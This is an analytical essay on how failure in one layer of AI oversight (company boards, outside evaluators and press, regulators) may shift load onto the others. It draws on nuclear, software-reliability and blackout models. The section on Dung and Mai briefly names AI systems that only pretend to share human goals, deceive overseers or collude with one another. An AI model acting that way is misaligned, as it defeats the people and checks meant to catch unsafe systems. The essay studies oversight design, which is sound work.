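# How failure in one layer of AI oversight shifts load onto the others

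## The three layers of oversight and the claim about them

Three layers of oversight check the companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). The first is the developer's own board and safety staff. The second is a looser group of evaluators, investors, journalists and employees who speak out, outside both management and the state. The third is the state's legislatures, regulators and courts. One layer can catch what another misses, but if one stops doing its job, its work may fall on the others, and they may not be able to handle it. Whether failure spreads this way in AI is an open question.

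The handover is easy to see in the case of Meta's chatbot rules. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows* reported in August 2025 that an internal Meta document allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to Jeff Horwitz, who wrote the story for the news agency Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, including its chief ethicist. Meta told Reuters that it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after the agency sent it questions earlier that month. Edward Markey, a US senator, then wrote to the company. According to his letter, which his office published, Meta made the change slightly later, after the story had made the rules public. Markey had already written to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about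 AI chatbots in September 2023.

Reuters caught what several departments at Meta had let through, and a senator followed up on its reporting. Nothing in the episode suggests that either had more work than they could manage. Work moved from one overseer to another, but the claim that failure spreads needs much more evidence than that.

### What each layer can see and compel

A layer of oversight is a set of institutions that can notice unsafe conduct by a developer and act on it. The layers differ in what they can see, what they can force a developer to do, and how fast they act.

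Corporate oversight means the checks inside the developer: its board, safety staff, internal audit and published safety framework (the document that sets out which dangers the company tests for and what it will do about them). These people can see the most, because test results and release plans are kept inside the company. They can also act fastest, since a manager can hold back a product the same day. But they depend on the management they check, and the results can vary. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) describes how Axon, which supplies equipment to police forces, followed its ethics board's advice not to sell facial recognition to law enforcement, while Google disbanded an external advisory council soon after launching it, amid an outcry over its membership.

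Stakeholder oversight covers everyone outside both management and the state who can put pressure on a company: evaluators, employees speaking out, investors, insurers, customers, campaign groups and the press. They see what the company publishes, what its products do in public, and what its employees leak. They can act within days, but they mostly lack the power to compel the company, even if they own it. Shareholder resolutions in the United States are generally non-binding, and replacing a board is expensive. Cihon and colleagues cite a count of 205 campaigns by activist investors in 2019, which won 76 board seats in total. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders hold a majority of the votes without owning a majority of the shares.

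Public oversight is carried out by legislatures, regulators, prosecutors, courts and government testing institutes. It has the strongest powers and is usually the slowest layer. Tort cases, in which injured people sue for damages, take years, and *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) gives the example of pending lawsuits that link chatbots to psychosis and suicide. US regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration have real enforcement tools, but each only in its own field. The power to examine AI systems and the power to act on the findings can also belong to different bodies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that only nine of 144 bodies with a governance role were dedicated AI regulators, and that governments had built the capacity to evaluate models without the authority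 to act on the results.

### The nuclear model

The closest detailed account of how such layers should fit together comes from nuclear power. Nuclear engineers have long relied on defence in depth, the use of several protections so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the International Nuclear Safety Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, applied the same idea to institutions in *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* (INSAG-27, 2017).

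INSAG's system consists of a strong industry, a strong regulator and a strong set of stakeholders. A strong part has the competence and capacity to do its own job, is willing to challenge the others and welcomes challenge in return. Each part should be independent of the others but open to them, so that a regulator keeps its distance from the industry without working in isolation. INSAG also wants several layers of oversight within each part. In the industry, the plant operator reviews its own safety first. The rest of the national industry then holds the operator to account, followed by two kinds of international peer review, one run by the industry's own association and one by outside bodies. Within the operating company, a safety overseer should sit outside the line of managers who run the plant and have a separate route to the chief executive.

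Paragraph 19 describes a sequence of fallbacks for when a part fails. If the industry fails to meet its responsibility for safety, the regulator can stop its operations. If stakeholders see that neither the industry nor the regulator is doing its job, they can use political pressure to prompt action.

INSAG limits what can be handed over, however. Stakeholder involvement is not meant to replace the regulator's responsibility for oversight, and INSAG accepts that the public generally lacks the technical background to judge a plant's safety. Political pressure can only lead someone else to inspect a reactor. INSAG's model also describes the transfer of work without working out how much spare capacity a regulator would need to take on a failing industry's problems, or what would happen if it had none.

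INSAG also counts parliaments among the stakeholders, as representatives of the public who can challenge both the industry and the regulator, whereas the definitions above make them part of public oversight. This changes how paragraph 19 reads. Newspapers and campaigners can raise the alarm, but only a legislature or a government can reform a regulator that has failed, so the final fallback depends on the state. A country whose regulator and parliament miss the same problems has fewer independent fallbacks than the three layers suggest.

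### Load, capacity and three versions of the claim

The claim about spreading failure depends on two quantities, load and capacity. A layer's load is the problems it must find, judge and act on in a given time. Its capacity is the load it can handle in that time with its staff, access, expertise and legal powers. The criteria for an oversight body in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) include funding, staffing, technical expertise, independence and the power to investigate and enforce. An agency with many good engineers still has little capacity if it has no right to see a developer's test results.

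Capacity also grows slowly. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of institutions where people must review what AI systems produce, argues that hiring adds capacity linearly at best, while the load on reviewers can grow at a compound rate. The analysis is about checking AI output, not the conduct of AI companies, but the same arithmetic would apply to a regulator that adds the same number of staff each year while its caseload grows by a fixed percentage.

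Suppose a regulator can handle 100 cases a year and receives 80. A developer then cuts its safety team, and 15 problems that the team would have caught reach the regulator instead. The regulator now has 95 cases, which it can still handle. This is load transfer, the weakest version of the claim. As in the Meta case, it may even be a sign that the system works.

If 40 problems arrive, the load is 120, which is above capacity. Staff then delay cases, check them superficially, or drop them. This is overload, the middle version of the claim. Supporting it requires showing both that the receiving layer was short of capacity and that the extra work came from the other layer's failure, since a regulator may be overloaded for other reasons.

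The strongest version of the claim is that failures cascade, meaning that one layer's failure causes another to fail. Overload does not always lead to this. A regulator that handles its usual 100 cases and sets 20 aside misses only those 20. But if its staff hurry through all 120, they may miss problems they would once have caught, leaving more for the courts and the press to handle. Anyone trying to establish a cascade also has to show that the overloaded layer added to the load on others in this way, which is the hardest step to observe.

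Other writers use "cascade" more loosely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a table of documented "failure cascades" between privacy, ethics, data quality and security. For example, a company bypasses quality checks to meet a deadline, and security then suffers. The table does not show how one overseer's failure causes the next to fail.

Work also changes form as it moves between layers. When a developer skips a test, the resulting work reaches the regulator later as an accident or a complaint, and reaches a court as a lawsuit. An anonymous expert in the Delphi study described below objected to calling governments responsible for AI risks at all. The expert compared governments to judges, who are not responsible for crimes, and said the government's job is to make somebody else address the risk. If that is right, a regulator can never really take over a developer's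 safety work. It can investigate, issue orders and punish, and those tasks may need more or fewer people than the original test.

### When failure does not cascade

Two layers may fail one after the other without the first failure causing the second. At least three other things can happen when a layer is weak, and each calls for a different response.

The layers may fail together from a shared cause, which engineers call common-cause failure. INSAG treats this as a separate danger and says that a robust system must not be vulnerable to a failure that affects all its components at once. If a regulator and a company both believe that an accident cannot happen, neither will look for it. More staff would help an overloaded regulator but would do little to correct a belief it shares with the company.

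Or the other layers may grow stronger in response. Cihon and colleagues tell the story of Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that used AI to classify the content of drone video. In 2018 an anonymous source, probably a Google employee, leaked the company's part in it to the news site Gizmodo. More than 3,000 employees then signed an open letter against the work, and Google's management announced that it would leave the project. The leak made it easier for other employees to speak, so each party's action added to the next one's strength. It does not always go so well. Hundreds of Amazon employees signed a letter that year asking the company to stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement, and management carried on. (Amazon did stop two years later, after IBM had done so and amid protests over police misconduct.)

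How far could the press alone make up for a missing regulator? Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, built a mathematical model of the question. Developers choose between safe and unsafe products, and safe ones cost more to make. Users choose whether to adopt a product, and some of them follow a careful news outlet that investigates developers. Let *b* be what a developer earns from an adoption, *c* the extra cost of safety, *x* the share of users who follow the careful outlet, and *q* the chance that the outlet judges a developer correctly. Followers adopt a safe product with probability *q* and an unsafe one with probability 1 − *q*. Everybody else treats the two alike. It follows from these payoffs that safety is worth its cost to the developer only when

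*x*(2*q* − 1)*b* > *c*.

With *b* = 10 and *c* = 4, if the outlet is right nine times in ten, developers gain from being safe once more than half of all users follow it. If the outlet is right only six times in ten, they never gain from being safe, even when everybody follows it. In their simulations, Correia da Fonseca and colleagues likewise found that safe development collapsed when reporting was too unreliable, or when good reporting or safety cost too much. The press does not grow in this model when the state withdraws, so the result shows only that the press can substitute for the state under some conditions. The model does suggest how overload could undo the benefit. Reporters with more leads than they can check will probably make more mistakes, and as *q* falls towards one half, their verdicts become no more accurate than a coin toss.

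The last possibility is that nobody takes up the work and the harm reaches the public. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect a loss of control over AI, describes oversight as a set of partly overlapping instruments with no single end-to-end system, which can leave gaps in accountability. A problem in such a gap adds nothing to any overseer's load, because no overseer has noticed it. A regulator may therefore have a light caseload either because companies are careful or because it isn't hearing about the careless ones.

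### Who has made the argument for AI

Several writers have argued that the overseers of AI depend on one another, though few have described this dependence in terms of load. Cihon and colleagues list nine kinds of actor who influence AI companies, from managers and workers to the media and governments, and stress that these interact and overlap. They class workers and investors as internal to the company, whereas the definitions above place investors and employees who speak out under stakeholder oversight. They examine what each actor can achieve, alone or with others, but not what happens to the other actors when one gives up.

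The closest thing to the claim is in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted between September and November 2025. A Delphi study is a survey in which experts answer in several rounds and see one another's reasoning between rounds. For nearly all of 24 risks, the experts gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies. The researchers concluded that these two groups are "at risk of weakening together rather than compensating for one another", because competition penalises developers that take precautions and tempts developers to lobby for weaker rules.

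This argument supports interdependence but only partly fits the cascade. Competition that weakens developers and governments at the same time is a common cause rather than a failure that spreads from one to the other. Lobbying does run from one layer to the other, but it reduces the regulator's powers rather than overloading it with cases. Saeri and colleagues also see a possible benefit in spreading responsibility widely, since each responsible actor can add a safeguard. But they see a risk of an "accountability sink", where nobody performs a duty that many share. All of this is the researchers' interpretation of expert ratings about something else, and they acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

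Tshilidzi Marwala's July 2026 essay for United Nations University, *We Keep Debating AI Law and AI Governance Separately*, comes closer to describing load transfer. He writes that courts end up dealing with problems nobody anticipated at the design stage, and that neither law nor governance can replace the other. His layers are law, governance and the weighing of trade-offs, which only loosely match the three used here, and he gives examples but no measurements. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) lists six conditions for legitimate AI governance, one of which is that institutions should "degrade gracefully under stress". This requires redundancy, variety and no single point of failure.

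No published study appears to have tested the claim on AI developers, partly because data are lacking. In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) used game theory and simulations with language models because, they explain, clear and abundant data on the effects of different regulatory mechanisms do not yet exist. A proper test would track one layer's caseload before and after another layer weakened, and check whether the first layer began to miss things it used to catch. The 2017 nuclear model is not such a test, because INSAG was recommending a design and had not measured one under strain.

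## When one cause defeats several layers at once

Suppose each of three layers of oversight misses a dangerous problem one time in ten. If their failures are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely, then by the product rule the chance that all three miss the same problem is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. This is part of the case for having several layers, and it is how engineers who practise defence in depth can build a very safe system from fairly ordinary parts.

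The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model is the best-known illustration of the idea. Each protection is a slice, and each hole is a condition in which that protection fails. An accident normally happens only when holes in all the slices line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses the model to examine how far AI safety techniques fail under the same conditions, starting with two extremes. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they all fail under exactly the same conditions, they fail together one time in ten, so using all ten is no safer than using one.

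### What a shared cause does to the odds

Real layers lie somewhere between those extremes, and reliability engineers often describe the middle ground with the beta-factor model. It divides each layer's failures into two groups. A share β comes from a cause that strikes every layer at once, and the rest come from causes peculiar to that layer. If each layer fails with probability *q*, the chance that all three fail is approximately

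β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)³.

Here β*q* is the chance that the shared cause occurs, and the cubed term applies the product rule to the remaining failures. With *q* = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the sum is 0.01 + 0.0007, or about 0.011. That is roughly eleven times the 0.001 that the product rule alone gives, even though nine out of ten failures in each layer are still independent.

Nearly all of the risk now comes from the shared cause, so another layer helps little. A fourth layer of the same quality would cut the risk tenfold if the layers were independent, but here it lowers the total only from 0.0107 to 0.0101, because it fails with the others whenever the shared cause occurs. Even a hundred layers could not bring the total below 0.01. Halving β brings it down to about 0.006 with the original three layers. On these numbers, a government would reduce risk more by making its existing overseers less alike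 than by adding a similar one.

The model is crude, because a shared cause may defeat two layers and spare the third, and *q* may be wrong, for instance when a backup has decayed unnoticed. Engineers can estimate β from records of component failures. Nobody has comparable records for boards, evaluators and regulators, so the numbers above are illustrations, not estimates of how well AI oversight works.

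### Evidence that separate protections fail together

In the 1980s, software engineers tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Some hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority's answer counts. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program for a simple anti-missile system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students wrote 27 versions from a single specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass an acceptance test on a different set of 200 random cases. The researchers then ran all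 27 on one million further cases and compared the output with that of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 cases with two or more failures.

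Shared teachers or classmates don't explain this, because a preliminary analysis found every common fault in versions from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Others wrote a check for whether three points lie on a straight line but forgot one of the ways they can. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may simply be harder than others, so that people working alone make mistakes in the same places. When they asked the programmers what had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a version that shared several faults with others.

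The result annoyed supporters of the method. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a group led by David Eckhardt of NASA had since tested programs written by a method close to the critics' own, and had also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. They also stressed how little they had claimed. Voting among three versions cut failures to about 40 cases in a million, from an average of about 700 for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. The shared faults therefore removed much of the benefit of the extra versions, but far from all of it.

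More testing may not solve the problem. Knight and Leveson cite a later study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. They suspect that the people who construct test data overlook the same things as the programmers. If so, an outside evaluator who designs tests for an AI model may well leave out hazards that the developer also missed.

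A good record can't establish independence either, at least where failures are very rare. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Anyone trying to show that AI overseers are independent when it comes to catastrophes would face the same difficulty, so a rule requiring proof of independence would have to rely on something other than a good record.

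N-version programming was long used mostly in safety-critical systems because it was expensive. Interest has revived now that language models can write programs cheaply, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). But the new versions are unlikely to be any more independent if the same language model writes them all.

Dung and Mai look for weaknesses shared by seven alignment techniques, which are methods meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. They compare the techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail, including a sudden jump in what AI can do, systems that only pretend to share human goals, systems that collude with one another, and developers who will not pay for safety.

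Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies now train their models. In one, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the better-rated ones. In another, an AI system rates the answers, and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three fail in the same five of the seven conditions, so a company that combines them gets much less protection than the number of techniques suggests. A better pair, in theory, is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity directly. The only condition that clearly defeats both is the danger that a model carries its training over to new situations in harmful ways, which defeats six of the seven techniques. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses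 to a more reliable one that fails where the others do.

Their comparison consists of judgments they call exploratory, and they ran no experiment. The text and table also disagree in places. According to the text, iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, may be open to deception and collusion, but the table lists it as vulnerable to neither. More importantly for the question here, the comparison covers technical safeguards and not governance, so it applies to institutions only by analogy. A regulator can discover that a company has misled it and change its methods, which a training technique cannot do.

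### Fukushima

Japan's institutions failed together in the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear disaster. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the plant, and four reactors lost electricity at the same time. More than 100,000 people had to leave the area. The Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, set up by Japan's parliament, reported in 2012 that the disaster had breached many layers of protection simultaneously. Even the power lines into the plant shared a weakness, as none of them could withstand a strong earthquake.

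The people responsible for checking the plant had not prepared for such an accident. In his foreword to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), Yukiya Amano, then director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, wrote that one reason was a widespread assumption in Japan that the country's plants were "so safe that an accident of this magnitude was simply unthinkable". The operators accepted this assumption, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it. The Japan Times' *Obsession with a safety myth* (2012) reports that a separate investigation committee appointed by the government similarly blamed a "safety myth" that had biased officials and power companies.

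According to INSAG, the expert group whose model of nuclear oversight appears in the previous section, other stakeholders shared and reinforced the assumption, which delayed safety improvements. An international team reviewed Japan's regulatory system in 2007, but serious deficiencies remained when the tsunami struck. In a footnote, INSAG doubts that such reviewers are fully independent, because they may appear to belong to the industry or the regulatory world and their reviews may be partly confidential to encourage candour. Anyone who counted the company, the regulator, the international reviewers and the public as four independent checks would have greatly overestimated the plant's protection.

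NAIIC found, however, that since 2006 both the regulators and the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had known that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated the plant, also knew that TEPCO had made no preparations for this, but gave it no specific instructions. NISA had told operators that they need not plan for a complete loss of power, and then asked them to write the report explaining why. NISA was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and TEPCO feared that new rules would interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. The shared cause was therefore more than a mistaken belief, because both organisations also had reasons not to examine that belief too closely.

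NISA knew about the tsunami danger and did not act on it. TEPCO's neglect had not given it so many cases that it overlooked the danger. The company, the regulator and the reviewers had all been weak on the same point for years, and none of the inquiries describes a failure that began in one of them and then overloaded the next.

Common-cause failure is therefore the better description, but it does not cover everything NAIIC found. The commission also describes regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. TEPCO worked through the power companies' federation to weaken new rules and prolong negotiations over them. Here one layer did damage another, by influencing it rather than by adding to its work. NAIIC blames the capture on the regulators' lack of expertise, so better-qualified staff might have resisted it.

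Something closer to a cascade began once the accident was under way. NISA should have led the response, but it was unprepared and failed to. The prime minister's office received information slowly and lost faith in TEPCO. It began contacting the company's headquarters and the plant directly, outside the planned chain of command, and the prime minister travelled to the site himself. According to NAIIC, this took up plant staff's time and attention and confused the line of command. The regulator's failure had drawn in another part of the state, which added to the load on the people trying to cool the reactors. A few days of emergency are weak evidence of how oversight works over years, but they show that a common cause and a cascade can occur in the same disaster.

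### How to tell a shared cause from a cascade

If two layers of oversight tend to fail together, either one has brought down the other or the same thing has weakened both. Joint failures alone are not enough to tell which. In the programming experiment, the versions ran separately and did not influence one another, so the excess of joint failures had to come from something they shared. Boards, evaluators and regulators influence one another constantly, so their joint failures could have either explanation.

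Caseloads are a better guide to whether layers failed through overload or a shared cause. In a cascade caused by overload, the receiving layer's load rises after its neighbour weakens. When the layers share a cause, the regulator's caseload may stay flat, or even fall if nobody is reporting the problem. The misses should differ too. An overloaded regulator misses the cases it did not get to, which are likely to be varied, while overseers with a common blind spot keep missing the same kind of problem, even when caseloads are low.

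Repairing one layer would give the most convincing evidence of whether overload or a shared cause weakened the others. Suppose a company rebuilds a safety team it had cut, and the regulator's caseload then falls. If the regulator's work improves, overload was probably the problem. If the regulator keeps missing the same hazards with fewer cases, the failures at the company and the regulator probably share a cause that the new team has not removed.

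When one layer fails after another, the first failure did not necessarily cause the second. Competition might lead a developer to cut its safety staff in the spring and a legislature to weaken a bill in the autumn. An observer might think the failure spread from the company to the state, even though the same pressure acted on both at different speeds. Common causes and shifting load can also reinforce each other, as when a shared mistake lets through so many dangerous products that the resulting accidents overload every layer.

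### What the overseers of AI have in common

Evidence is probably the most important thing that the layers of AI oversight share. Test results and release plans stay inside the company, as the previous section explained. The board reads reports by the company's own staff. Evaluators usually need the developer's permission to test a model before its release, and a regulator that cannot demand data has to work from what the company publishes. If the developer's tests miss a hazard, all of these people may approve the model in good faith, even if none of them is overworked or careless.

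Dung and Mai ran into a small example when they asked whether training on ratings by AI systems protects a model against emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow bad task makes it misbehave much more broadly. The original experiments mostly used models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI trains those models on AI ratings, so Dung and Mai had to leave the question open and rely on what seemed plausible. Outsiders trying to check their answer would lack the same information.

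Agreement between overseers also means less when they rely on the same evidence. Some engineers had proposed testing software by running two versions and treating the output as correct whenever they agreed, but Knight and Leveson pointed out that this would miss the errors both versions share. Similarly, if a board, an evaluator and a regulator all approve a model after reading the same test report, an error in the report could mislead all three. The Japanese nuclear regulator NISA went further and asked the operators to write the justification for its own decision.

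Independent evidence can be useful even when it is weak. Suppose that the developer's evidence fails to show a hazard one time in twenty, and that each of three overseers overlooks one in ten of the hazards it does show. All three then miss a hazard about 5.1 per cent of the time, almost always because the evidence never showed it. If one overseer instead uses an independent source that fails to show the hazard one time in five, the chance that all three miss it drops to about 1.7 per cent. These figures are invented, but the effect may help explain why a journalist with a few good contacts inside a company can add so much. Reuters uncovered Meta's chatbot rules because it had seen an internal document rather than relying on the company's public account.

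The dependence is strongest before release, and for systems that a developer uses only internally. Once a product is on sale, anybody can try it, users complain, and injured people may sue. These sources of information are much harder for one company to control, but they reveal problems only after people have encountered them.

There is less evidence about funding. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent research on AI safety, including better ways to test models. The money came from both the companies and charitable donors. If developers pay both their own safety staff and some of the outsiders who check their work, a bad year for the industry could weaken both groups at once. The fund is not evidence, however, that researchers with industry money are less critical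 of the companies.

People move between the layers as well. Paul Christiano led alignment work at the developer OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center in 2021, where the outside evaluator METR began. In April 2024 the US government named him head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute. Such moves may spread one set of assumptions across all three layers, but they also bring expertise to bodies that badly need it, and the Japanese regulators' lack of expertise left them open to capture. A ban on such moves would not remove every shared blind spot either, since the programmers in Virginia and California made the same mistakes despite working separately.

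The fear of losing a race could affect more of the system than money or careers. Dung and Mai expect private developers to avoid the safest techniques if these would put them behind their rivals, and they think publicly financed projects might escape that pressure. Saeri and colleagues argue that competition also tempts developers to lobby for weaker rules. Governments compete with each other too. A US executive order of January 2025 made it national policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance", and a state that wants its companies to win has some of the same conflict of interest as the ministry that housed NISA. Among stakeholders, investors may lose money if their company falls behind, but campaign groups and most journalists do not. These groups and journalists are probably the overseers least exposed to this pressure, but they are also among those with the least power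 to make a developer stop.

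## How undone work passes to the next layer and overloads it

Layers of oversight that share no evidence, money or beliefs can still fail together if one leaves more work undone than the next can handle. Suppose that a developer's products contain 100 safety problems a year and that three layers check for them in turn. The first layer finds 90. The other 10 reach the second layer, which can examine 20 a year and finds 80 per cent of those it examines, so it finds eight. The last two reach the third layer, which can examine 10 a year and finds half of those it examines, so one problem escapes all three layers.

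Now suppose the developer cuts its safety staff and the first layer finds only 60. Forty problems reach the second layer, which examines 20 and finds 16. The third layer receives the remaining 24, examines 10 and finds five, so 19 problems escape.

| | Reach second layer | Second layer finds | Reach third layer | Third layer finds | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer finds 90 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
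| First layer finds 60 | 40 | 16 | 24 | 5 | 19 |
| First layer finds 60, others have unlimited capacity | 40 | 32 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The last row separates the effect of transfer from that of overload. If the later layers never ran out of time, four problems would escape instead of one, because four times as many got past the first layer. The other 15 escape because the second and third layers run out of time.

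The damage grows faster as the first layer gets worse. While the first layer finds at least 80 problems, the other two can check everything it misses, and together they catch nine-tenths of it. Below 80, the second layer is full, so each further miss goes straight to the third, which catches half. Below 74, the third layer is full too, and every further miss escapes. As a result, only one more problem escapes when the first layer slips from 90 to 80, but ten more escape when it slips from 70 to 60. Someone who saw the early decline do little harm could badly underestimate the harm from a further decline.

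This is a cascade in the strict sense, because the third layer is overloaded only because the second is. If the second layer could examine all 40 problems, it would pass on eight, which the third could handle. Adding room for 20 more cases at the second layer would cut the number of escapes from 19 to four, while adding it at the third would cut them only to 12.

Yet the overloaded layers would look successful, because the second finds twice as many problems as before and the third finds five times as many. A legislature that judged its regulator by the number of violations it caught would conclude that the regulator was performing better than ever.

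The second layer might also hurry through all 40 cases instead of examining 20 properly. This would work better as long as its staff still recognised more than 40 per cent of the problems. If haste cut their success rate to 30 per cent, they would find only 12, and 23 problems would escape. Real problems vary in seriousness, so picking out the most dangerous cases first would probably be better still, but the example treats all problems as equally serious.

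### Delay before the limit

Annual totals also hide delays. Cases arrive irregularly, and staff who were idle in March can't use that time on a rush of cases in May. The simplest model of a queue has one team that takes cases in order, with random arrivals and cases of randomly varying length. If λ cases arrive in an average month and the team can finish μ, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is

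1/(μ − λ).

If a team can finish 20 cases a month, a case takes an average of 0.1 month, or about three days, when 10 arrive each month. The average is half a month when 18 arrive and two months when 19.5 arrive. Going from 18 to 19.5 adds only 8 per cent to the team's work but quadruples the time a case takes and raises the average number of open cases from nine to 39. Once arrivals reach 20, the formula no longer applies and the backlog grows without limit.

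So a layer can become very slow before its load exceeds its capacity. Suppose a developer submits a model for review one month before release. In this queue, about 14 per cent of reviews take longer than a month when 18 cases arrive, compared with 61 per cent when 19.5 arrive. If the developer doesn't wait, the late reviews can no longer prevent harm, and somebody else has to deal with any problems in those models.

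The exact figures depend on the assumptions. If every case took the same time, the wait before work began would be half as long, though it would still rise steeply near capacity. After a rise in cases, delays would build up gradually, because a queue this close to capacity can take years to settle at its average. Since the formula depends only on the gap between μ and λ, preventing one case a month helps as much as being able to finish one more.

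### The CASCADE model

In both calculations work moves in one direction, but a failure in any layer might add to the load on all the others. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2005), in *A Loading-Dependent Model of Probabilistic Cascading Failure*, built a model of this kind to study large blackouts. They call it CASCADE, and after rescaling the loads it works as follows:

1. Each of *n* identical components starts with a random load between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and fails if its load exceeds 1.
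2. A disturbance adds *d* to every component's load, and some components may fail.
3. Each failure adds *p* to the load of every component that is still working, which may cause more to fail.
4. The third step repeats until a round passes with no new failures.

*A probabilistic loading-dependent model of cascading failure and possible implications for blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2003) works through an example with five components, using loads that have not been rescaled. The components start with loads of 8, 6, 7, 4 and 1 and fail above 9.5. A disturbance adds 3 to each load, and the first and third components fail. Each failure adds 1 to the others, so the second component, which had reached 9 after the disturbance, rises to 11 and fails. That pushes the fourth from 9 to 10, and it fails too. The fifth ends at 8 and survives. Transferred load therefore caused two of the four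 failures.

The probability that exactly *r* of the *n* components fail is

P(*r* fail) = C(*n*, *r*) · *d* · (*rp* + *d*)^(*r* − 1) · (1 − *rp* − *d*)^(*n* − *r*),

where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* components from *n*. Both papers contain this formula, which holds when *np* + *d* is at most 1. Beyond that point the model still works but needs an extended version.

With three components and a disturbance of 0.1, the formula gives these probabilities:

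| Load added by each failure (*p*) | None fail | One fails | Two fail | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.243 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.729 | 0.192 | 0.063 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 0.729 | 0.108 | 0.063 | 0.100 |

The chance that nothing fails is the same in every row, because no load moves until something has failed. Transfer affects only how far a failure spreads. With *p* = 0, all three components fail only if each starts above 0.9. With *p* = 0.3, the most heavily loaded one must still start above 0.9, but the next need only start above 0.6 and the last above 0.3. When at least one component fails, all three fail in 37 per cent of cases with *p* = 0.3, compared with 0.4 per cent with *p* = 0.

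The middle row also shows how easily overload could be mistaken for a shared cause. The beta-factor model in the previous section gave a 0.011 chance of losing all three layers when a tenth of each layer's failures came from a shared cause. CASCADE gives 0.016 with no shared cause if each failure adds 0.1 to the load on the others.

Dobson and colleagues show that CASCADE is equivalent to a queue in which one clerk serves *n* customers who arrive at random times during an hour. The clerk is busy with something else until time *d* and then spends time *p* on each customer. The number of components that fail is the number of customers who arrive before the clerk is first free.

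Dobson and colleagues ran the model with 1,000 components and raised the average starting load towards the level at which components fail. At 60 per cent of that level, large cascades were extremely unlikely. At 80 per cent they were much more likely, and cascade sizes followed a pattern similar to that of North American blackouts. At 90 per cent, all 1,000 components failed in four runs out of five, and in the rest, few or none failed.

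### The blackout of 14 August 2003

One of the blackouts behind this research hit the north-eastern United States and Ontario, Canada, on 14 August 2003. The two governments set up an inquiry the next day. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003), the blackout affected an area with about 50 million people, and parts of the United States had no power for two days.

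The trouble began in FirstEnergy's network in northern Ohio. A generating unit on Lake Erie shut down at 13:31, so the company had to bring in more power from elsewhere. Three major transmission lines then failed between 15:05 and 15:41. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, explains that the lines had touched overgrown trees. All three were within their emergency limits, carrying 44, 88 and 93 per cent of their emergency ratings. *How and Why the Blackout Began*, a chapter of the task force's interim report, calls FirstEnergy's neglect of the trees the "common cause" of all three failures.

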